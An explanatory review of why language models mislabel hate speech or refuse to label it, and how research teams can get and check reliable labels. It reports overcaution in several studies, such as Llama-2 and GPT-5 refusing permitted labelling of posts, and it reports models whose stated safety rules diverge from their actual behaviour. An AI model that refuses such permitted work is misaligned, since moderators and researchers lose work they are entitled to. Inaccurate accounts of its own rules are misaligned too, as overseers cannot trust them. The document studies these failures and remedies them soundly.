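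Zhao and colleagues add that the harmfulness signals may vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal signals are more alike across categories. If that holds for kinds of hate, training a model to refuse one kind of abusive request could make it refuse to label posts of quite another kind. Learning to recognise antisemitism, however, might do little to help it recognise contempt for disabled people. This is an extrapolation, since the study didn't compare types of hate speech in posts.

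A harmfulness signal that remains in a chat model even when it refuses a request should be usable for detection. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build Latent Guard, a detector of harmful requests. It performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for the same task, and did especially well on harmless requests that the chat model had refused.

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) used a safety-aligned model's caution more simply, to remove toxic conversations from chatbot training data. For each exchange, they asked Llama-2-Chat whether it was safe to generate the next turn, yes or no, and compared the scores of the two words. If "no" had a probability of at least 50%, they labelled the exchange toxic. They averaged the results over ten versions of the prompt to reduce the influence of wording.

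This method, called the refusal approach, reads the two scores that a refusal would otherwise displace, so the model never gets to refuse. The best Llama-2-Chat models reached an average F1 of 90.3% over two collections, against 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective. On the collection of offensive exchanges, the 13B model did best, at 91.2%. In tests by Dönmez and colleagues, a model of the same size and family scored 0.16 (or 16%) on hate speech, mainly because most of its written replies were unusable. The posts and questions were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that the model could recognise far more toxic text than it labelled in its written replies.

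The test was rather easy, though. The non-toxic exchanges were small talk between crowdworkers playing assigned characters, while the toxic ones came from sources such as Reddit and attempts to provoke chatbots. A classifier could do well by separating friendly chat from anything hostile or contentious, and the collections had no set of counterspeech or reclaimed slurs that would have exposed this shortcut. The commercial services were also at a disadvantage in the second collection, which included replies that overlooked a user's distress. Perspective, which was not designed to detect such replies, flagged only 20% of them.

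Llama-2-Chat also beat three families of instruction-tuned models. Cheruvu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method works best with safety-aligned models, but the families differ in many ways besides alignment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Separate signals for recognition and refusal can explain why a model refuses to label a post that it could have labelled correctly. They are also consistent with partial refusals, in which the model gives the right label with a warning. But they can't explain why a model confidently labels a hateful post "not hateful", because in that case the model has either failed to recognise the hate or used a different concept of hate from the researcher's.

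### A definition the model has already learned

A model that labels posts has been trained on text that includes moderation policies, arguments about free speech and many comments that somebody called toxic. It may have learned a definition of toxicity from this text that partly overrides the one in the prompt. If so, a label that is wrong under the prompt's definition can be correct under the learned one.

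Casanova and colleagues tested this with a measure they call definition-specific familiarity. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, or whatever label the dataset used. They then compared the explanation with the dataset's official definition, using six programs that convert text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The measure is the average similarity. It needs no labelled posts, so a researcher can calculate it before choosing a model.

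The main experiments used nine models and five toxicity datasets, and a sixth dataset brought the number of model-dataset pairs to 54. Models were more accurate on datasets whose definition of toxicity resembled their own. After removing average differences between datasets, the correlation between this familiarity and accuracy was +0.41 (95% interval +0.15 to +0.62), which accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation. Memorisation of the posts does not explain the result, because three measures of it had slightly negative correlations with accuracy, between −0.15 and −0.19.

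With four labelled examples in the prompt, the correlation was +0.62, higher than without any, so the examples did not replace the model's idea with the dataset's.

Wrong labels also proved hard to change. When a model mislabelled a post in response to a bare question, Casanova and colleagues tried again with prompts that added definitions, examples or both. These prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, and larger models were not consistently easier to correct. The prompts corrected 51.8% of errors in which the model had stated a confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% of those in which it had stated a confidence above 90%.

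The net gain was smaller. With the bare question, the models mislabelled about 20 posts in 100. Correcting 34.8% of those errors would fix about seven, yet none of the improved prompts raised average accuracy by as much as two percentage points. On average, the prompts must also have made about five correct labels wrong per 100 posts.

The correlation may have another explanation, because it controls for the dataset but not for the general quality of the model. A better model might write better definitions and also label more accurately, without one causing the other. Some of the "errors" that models did not correct may also be mistakes in the reference labels. Casanova and colleagues repeated the correction test on a dataset designed to reduce bias against identity groups, and all nine models still corrected fewer than half their errors. This test addresses labels biased against identity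 groups, but not other kinds of labeling mistakes.

Models do respond to the definition in the prompt, however, flagging fewer posts when it is narrow and more when it is broad. They seem to start from the learned definition and adjust partway toward the written one.

The experiment cannot show whether the anchor comes from pretraining or from safety alignment, because all nine models were instruction-tuned. The other evidence favours pretraining. Casanova and colleagues also tested irony and subjectivity, two labels that developers have little reason to cover in safety training. Familiarity with the definition again went with higher accuracy (a correlation of +0.34, from only 18 pairs), and examples corrected 45.0% of 3,052 errors. If errors on these labels are similarly hard to correct, safety training is unlikely to be the main cause.

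The four models in Wang and Song's test shared some errors, which also suggests that the errors come from pretraining data. The models came from different developers but were probably trained on much of the same web text. Du's finding that models represent truthfulness similarly before and after tuning is also consistent with this explanation, though less directly.

Safety training could also produce shared errors, because it contains thousands of judgements about what is harmful, and developers may copy each other's policies or train on each other's outputs. A reasonable guess is that pretraining supplies most of the concept of harm, and that alignment changes how much evidence the model needs before applying it. Researchers could test this by measuring definition-specific familiarity in a base model and its tuned versions, with enough examples in the prompt for the base model to answer.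 If tuning changed the rate of flagging but barely changed the definition, that would support this guess.

A learned definition explains over-flagging and under-flagging equally well. A model with a broad definition of hate speech will flag insults that a narrow policy permits, and one that associates toxicity with rude words will miss a polite stereotype. A learned definition also explains why models can be confident and wrong, since they may be applying their own definition with confidence. It doesn't explain refusals, or why Hu could change a model's labels by swapping the letters A and B.

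### Too little toxic text in pretraining

Developers often filter toxic pages out of the pretraining data so that the model won't imitate them. This filtering is a separate safety measure from safety alignment, which comes later, and it may reduce the model's ability to recognise toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) described a trade-off between improving toxicity identification and reducing toxic generation. It also found that fine-tuning reduced the effects of choices about pretraining data but didn't eliminate them, so developers can't rely on later training to restore what filtering removed.

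In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment under controlled conditions. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds. As the share rose, the models got steadily better at detecting toxic statements in ToxiGen. A moderate share of 4chan text also improved their general knowledge. The base models wrote more toxic text as well, which is why developers filter such data, but the researchers found that this toxicity was then easier to suppress.

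They propose a mechanism, which they first tried out in a toy model. The model had to represent twelve patterns in a space of only four dimensions, so the patterns had to overlap. If v(i) is the direction that represents pattern i, as a vector of length 1, its entanglement is

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other patterns j.

A value of 0 means the pattern overlaps with no other, and 1 means it shares a direction with another. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding more examples of them reduced their entanglement to the general level.

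One possible explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in nearly the same way as something more common, such as swearing, anger or the mention of a minority. A classifier built on that model would miss polite hate and flag harmless posts that contain any of these. Its d′, which measures how well it separates toxic from harmless text, would be low, and changing its threshold would not help.

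Li and colleagues found modest evidence that pretraining on toxic text gives Olmo-1B a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones. When 4chan text made up 25% of the pretraining data, the classifiers were about one point more accurate on average (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more of them were highly accurate. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the model's representation of toxicity, about 11 were toxic words in the version trained on 4chan, compared with about 6 in the version trained without it.

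Besides being toxic, 4chan text is informal, argumentative and full of talk about social groups, and any of these other traits might help a model otherwise trained only on cleaned-up web pages. Adding the same amount of text from a civil forum would have been a useful control. The models were also very small by current standards and were trained on only about 20 to 26 billion tokens of text. Large models are trained on far more data, which may still contain plenty of abuse after filtering because filters miss some.

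Recognition doesn't have to come at the price of imitation. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, kept toxic text in the pretraining data but avoided rewarding the model for predicting it. In the simplest case, the training loss for a passage is

L = −Σ m(t) × log P(token t | all earlier tokens),

where m(t) is 0 for a toxic token and 1 for any other. Suppose a page quotes an abusive comment and then reports that a moderator deleted it for attacking Muslims. The model gets no credit for predicting the comment, but it has to make sense of the comment to predict what the moderator did. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues found that this method improved the recognition of toxic content without making the model's own responses more toxic. So the harm to recognition comes from never reading toxic text, and a model can read it without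 learning to write it.

Training-data filters could explain why models recognize hostile text about some groups better than others, though they can't explain why a model refuses. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* found that these filters over-flag mentions of some groups. A model trained on the remaining text would have been trained on less text about those groups, both hostile and friendly, which might make it worse at telling the two apart. No experiment seems to have traced this effect from the filter to the model's labels.

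### Which errors each explanation fits

The explanations make different predictions about what a researcher would find on looking closer at a batch of errors.

| Explanation | Errors it fits | Errors it doesn't fit | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal outscores the label | Full refusals, and refusal rates that jump with small changes in wording | Most wrong labels | A forced choice gives the right label for refused posts |
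| Recognition and refusal are separate | Refusals of posts the model could label, and partial refusals | Missed hate and false alarms | Internal activity separates hateful from harmless posts among those refused |
| The model applies a learned definition | Confident over-flagging or under-flagging, and errors shared by many models | Refusals, and labels that change with the order of the options | The errors agree with the definition the model gives when asked |
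| Pretraining left out toxic text | Missed hate and false alarms together (a low d′) | Refusals | The base model makes the same errors, and more toxic pretraining text reduces them |

The top two rows explain the same event at different levels. A refusal replaces a label by outscoring it, and separate internal signals explain why the model may still have had a good label to give. Together, these explanations account well for Llama-2-13B, which seldom gave a usable answer but was mostly right when it did.

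These explanations fit GPT-5 less completely. It refused most often when the text and image each looked hateful but the combination was not hateful. If it had identified those posts as harmless overall, there would have been no reason for it to refuse so many of them. It may have responded to the wording before it identified the meaning, or it may never have identified the meaning at all.

Comparing models from the same family can rule out some causes of wrong labels. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B hardly distinguished harmful from harmless items, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which shares its pretraining, did much better. Llama-3.1-8B must therefore have had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it properly. Its strong preference for the letter A is a more likely cause than filtering of the pretraining data.

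Missed stereotypes are the hardest errors to explain. A model may miss the bias in the remark about lowering standards to hire more women because it treats only insults as toxic, because its training data included too few such remarks alongside people's objections to them, or because it doesn't connect the remark with a group at all, as with the reduced awareness of race in aligned Llama models. Asking the model to define a stereotype would help test the first explanation, and testing the base version would help with the second. To test the third, one could ask the model whom the remark is about before asking whether it is biased. If it names women and still answers "not biased", the error must have another cause.

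## Ways to get reliable labels, and what they cost

A team with unreliable labels can change its prompt within minutes and at almost no cost. If errors remain, it can let the model reason before answering, or switch to a model trained for moderation. Only the model's developer can fix some of the problems. For every remedy, the team also needs posts labelled by people to tell whether the change helped.

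### Changing the request

A good request explains what the text is, what counts as hateful and how to answer. For example, a researcher could write: "The text below is a comment from a news site. Does it attack people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability? Quoting or reporting such an attack does not count. Answer A for yes or B for no." The first sentence shows that the user wants a judgement of somebody else's words, which may prevent a refusal. The definition moves the model's threshold closer to the researcher's. The sentence about quotation should reduce false alarms on counterspeech, as a similar explanation did for GPT-4.

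A fixed answer format prevents other failures, such as replies that give both labels or surround the label with moral advice. OpenAI (2024) planned a setting for this in the first draft of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The model would use minimal formatting and leave out chatty text when a program would be reading its replies.

Letters seem to work well as answers when there are several categories. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, found that their models did substantially better answering with a category's letter than writing out its name. But a model may favour one letter, as Llama-3.1-8B apparently did in Hu's test, so a sample is worth labelling again with the letters swapped.

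Forcing a model to pick a letter also hides refusals, and its label for a post it would have refused may be little better than a guess. The team can let the model reply freely to a sample of posts, then have people check the forced labels for the ones it refused.

Some models expose the scores behind their answers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of the tokens "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the point in the answer where the label belongs, and used the softmax function to turn them into a probability that the label is "Unsafe". They can then flag a text only when this probability exceeds a threshold set using human-labelled texts.

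Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute for using its token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues tested both measures on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. With each threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the model caught 30.6% of unsafe texts using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. On five of the nine benchmarks, it caught none using stated confidence. This is probably because a model states only a few different numbers. If it gives a confidence of 95 to many safe and unsafe texts, any threshold flags all of them or none.

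None of these changes corrects a wrong judgement. If the model scores a polite stereotype below a harmless joke that contains a swear word, no threshold will flag the stereotype without also flagging the joke. Casanova and colleagues found that better definitions and examples help only a little.

### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which often makes them more accurate. Chegini and colleagues tested whether this also helps when a platform can tolerate very few false alarms. The models had to decide whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, was unsafe. One of their models, a version of Llama-3-8B trained further on safety labels and written reasoning, was 80.6% accurate with reasoning and 76.9% without. But when they limited false alarms to 1% of safe texts, the model caught only 13.8% of the unsafe texts with reasoning,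 compared with 40.0% without.

At the default threshold, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. The table applies these rates to an imaginary platform with 100,000 posts, 5.8% of them hateful.

| Setting | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 4,460 | 14,410 | 24% |
| Reasoning, 1% limit | 800 | 940 | 46% |
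| No reasoning, 1% limit | 2,320 | 940 | 71% |

The default threshold would be unusable for automatic removal because three in four removed posts would be harmless. With the stricter threshold, if the model used reasoning, the platform would miss almost two thirds of the hateful posts it could otherwise catch.

This seems to happen because reasoning makes the model too sure of its mistakes. In one example, a user asked for a one-minute YouTube script about making money with AI tools. The researchers measured the probability of "unsafe" after each token of the model's reasoning. It started at 9% and fell to 0% as the model called the project potentially educational. The probability jumped to 65% after the words "However, it" and had reached 99% by the time the model had discussed get-rich-quick schemes. A threshold can't separate this false alarm from a correct detection, because both have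 a probability close to 100%.

The size of the loss depends on the model. Before the extra training, Llama-3-8B caught 29.5% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.8% without, under the same 1% limit. Its accuracy was also slightly lower with reasoning (77.7% against 80.0%). So most of the large gap appeared only after training on written reasoning. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, caught 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without, although its accuracy was almost the same either way.

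One of two remedies Chegini and colleagues tried was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one benchmark, this raised the share of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B caught from 21.5% to 40.1% when it reasoned before answering. Answering directly, without reasoning, still worked better overall.

The other remedy was to average the probabilities from a run with reasoning and a run without. The researchers demonstrated this on a different task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. With averaging, QwQ-32B's accuracy was 86.0%, about the same as with reasoning alone, and it caught 58.0% of the unsupported answers under the 1% limit, more than with either method alone. Averaging requires a second run for every text, and the run with reasoning is much longer. The reasoning about the YouTube video takes up more than 80 tokens, compared with one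 for a direct label.

A platform that removes posts automatically should therefore start with direct answers and a strict threshold. A researcher estimating how much hate a forum contains may prefer reasoning, since overall accuracy matters more there. Both should check that their choice works on their own texts, because the study used chatbot exchanges and the label "unsafe" rather than "hateful".

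### Models trained for moderation

Another option is to train a model on the labelling task itself. Edman and colleagues combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related abuse into about 650,000 examples, then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer questions about them. They called the result HIPPO and tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. Most tasks involved choosing a label, but two required rewriting toxic text or marking the toxic words. The scores are mainly F1 scores averaged over the possible labels, from 0 to 100.

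| Model | Average over 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 50.4 |
| GPT5-mini | 55.3 |
| HIPPO, trained without the dataset being tested | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B trained only on the dataset being tested | 68.0 |
| Best published system for each task | 68.5 |
| HIPPO | 70.3 |

The full training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 19.9 points, but the gain fell to 6.0 points when the training left out the dataset being tested. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how that dataset's annotators used their labels. The effect was clearest on a pair of follow-up questions in HatEval19, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants. The untrained model scored 33.3 on them, the version trained on the other datasets scored 29.3, and the fully trained version scored 80.0.

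The comparison with GPT5-mini has the same limitation. GPT5-mini had seen no examples of how each dataset's annotators labeled text, and its prompts left out the datasets' definitions and guidelines. It still beat HIPPO 66.8 to 56.8 on HatEval19's main question, whether a tweet is hateful. For a team with its own written policy, HIPPO's advantage would probably be smaller than the averages suggest.

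The comparison between the third and fourth rows is more useful for such a team. Training on the right dataset alone gave a much higher score than training on all the others together. The smallest of those datasets had about 4,000 training examples, so a few thousand posts labelled by the team's own annotators may be more useful than a general moderation model. Labelling them costs far more than the computing, since training HIPPO took about a day on one Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work.

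Making the model larger helps up to a point. A version with 32 billion parameters took four days to train and averaged only 1.4 points higher. A version with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 29.4, in part because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no" when asked to.

Training only on English also made HIPPO less accurate than the untrained Qwen3-4B at labelling posts in other languages, and it was especially poor at recognising slurs. A version trained on 1,000 examples from each dataset classified posts about as well as the untrained model and generally did better on HateCheck, the collection of short test sentences. Teams that work in other languages can add training examples in those languages or translate posts into English first, though translation may lose the slur that makes a post hateful.

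Some moderation models, such as Google's ShieldGemma, read a written policy along with each text, so a team whose rules change often can update the definition without retraining the model. But adding a sentence to the policy can have side effects. The sentence Chance and Chang added about reclaimed slurs also lowered ShieldGemma's scores for derogatory uses.

### What developers can change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) already permits labelling. It instructs models to transform or analyse text that a user has supplied, even if the output would otherwise be off limits. It lists classifying among these tasks and names content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. The justification is that the user already has the text, so working on it adds very little risk.

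OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version as covering every reason the company wants its models to refuse. By that standard, refusing to say whether a post is hateful is a fault in the model, not a policy. Yet GPT-5 refused to label 22.2% of the posts that Sun, Zheng and colleagues gave it. Those posts included images, and OpenAI may also block requests with systems that the Model Spec does not govern, so the model itself may not have been at fault every time.

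GPT-5's record also suggests that safe-completion training, which judges the safety of the output rather than the request, doesn't solve the problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that GPT-5, which was trained this way, gave fewer outright refusals and more safe redirections and partial answers than the earlier model o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. This helps someone with a delicate question about medicines, but a labelling program can't use an explanation of why a post might hurt people. Such a reply is also harder to count than a refusal because it may not contain the words "I can't".

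Anthropic instead trains its models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025). Under any approach, models may not behave as intended, and asking them about their rules is not a reliable way to find out. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) had four models state their safety rules for 45 categories of harm, then tested whether they followed them. Llama-3.3-70B stated that it refused all requests in 36 of the categories, but on average its behaviour matched its stated rules only about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini matched its rules 80% of the time, but it gave no clear rule for 13 categories. These rules concerned harmful requests, but a model's statement that it will label hate speech is probably no more reliable.

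The GDELT Project, which catalogues news media from around the world, argues that developers should train detection and generation separately, so that a model is as accurate as possible when it identifies harmful content and errs on the side of safety when it produces content. It bases this argument on tests of models that describe images. One model labelled every image of an LGBTQ+-related protest in Europe as supportive, including protests against LGBTQ+ rights, so a filter built on it to block anti-LGBTQ+ images would let them through.

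According to the GDELT Project, several models described such images correctly at first and became less accurate as their developers worked on reducing bias. Research on hate speech labels mostly lacks this kind of before-and-after evidence. However, the post doesn't include the models' names or error counts, and successive versions of a commercial model can differ in many other ways.

Separate training need not mean separate models. A developer could add examples of labelling abusive posts to the same model's safety training.

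One objection is that people can present a harmful request as analysis. For example, someone who wants propaganda might ask for a sample to study. To prevent this, OpenAI allows the model to work only with material the user has supplied, and forbids it to fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. These limits apply even when the user has a good cause, such as research. Labelling is among the safest kinds of analysis under this rule, because a reply of "hateful" gives the user nothing to misuse. The concern is more serious when the user wants a long explanation or a rewritten version, because the model must produce new text.

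Accurate detection could also cause harm. A government could use a model that recognises protests to find the protesters, although the GDELT Project finds it hard to imagine a harmful use for a model that spots attacks on minorities or on protesters. Edman and colleagues mention aggressive censorship as a possible misuse of HIPPO. These risks are a reason to be careful about who gets to use a detector and for what, but a weak reason to make general-purpose models bad at detection, because anyone with public data and a day on one processor can train their own detector.

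### Checking the labels

Measuring how good the model's labels are requires people to label some of the same posts, preferably without seeing the model's answers. A simple random sample is inefficient when hate is rare, because 500 posts might include only about 30 hateful ones. Sampling separately from the posts the model flagged, those it didn't flag and those it refused to label is better. In an invented example, a model has processed 100,000 posts, and annotators label 300 from each of these three groups.

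| Model's output | Posts | Hateful, according to annotators | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 180 of 300 | 4,800 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 3 of 300 | 900 |
| Refused | 2,000 | 150 of 300 | 1,000 |

The estimated total is 6,700 hateful posts, or 6.7%. The model's labels would have given about 8%, and the annotators' estimate would have been 5.8% without the refused posts. The model caught about 72% of the hateful posts (4,800 of 6,700) if refusals count as misses.

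The estimate of 900 missed posts is the least certain number in the table. Three hateful posts in a sample of 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 190 to 2,600 missed posts. Even if the other two estimates were exact, the share of hateful posts caught could be anywhere from 57% to 80%. Extra annotation should therefore go mainly to posts that the model didn't flag, even though most will be dull.

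Measuring error rates for each targeted group and language takes much more work. If a model misses 10% of the hateful posts about a group, measuring that rate to within 3 or 4 points takes about 300 hateful posts about that group, and measuring false alarms takes a similar number of harmless posts. Five groups in two languages would require 6,000 posts. With two annotators for each post and 30 seconds per label, that is 100 hours of work, not counting the time needed to find enough hateful posts. A team that can't label that many posts could start with the groups and languages for which the model refuses most often.

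Counting refusals also requires care. Mittal used a list of 48 phrases to classify replies and passed the ambiguous ones to another model, a sensible way to save money. The program also counted every reply shorter than 30 characters as a refusal. That may be reasonable for requests that call for a long answer, but in a labelling project it would count every one-word label as a refusal.

A check also goes out of date, because developers change their models without saying so. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to track such changes, AI Watchman, which they describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. About every two weeks, the system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the rates for some topics changed abruptly.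 Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, and in early September GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20%, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

Each topic had only about ten pages, so a change on one or two pages could produce a large jump. The increase for abortion came from two pages. A model's responses also vary between runs, so Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, but that a single run isn't enough to establish a change.

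Unannounced changes to a model could also affect labelling, although GPT-4.1's refusals came when it was asked to repeat a text, and many cited the length of the page. A team can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled posts, including some that the model once refused, and rerunning it at regular intervals and whenever the model's version changes. Each post needs several runs. If a model refuses a post 75% of the time, one run has a 25% chance of missing the problem, while three runs have a less than 2% chance. Someone should also read a sample of the replies each time, since a list of refusal phrases written for one version may not match the wording of the next.

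If the team stores the weights of an open model, the model will not change without notice. For a study that takes months, that stability may be worth a small loss of accuracy.
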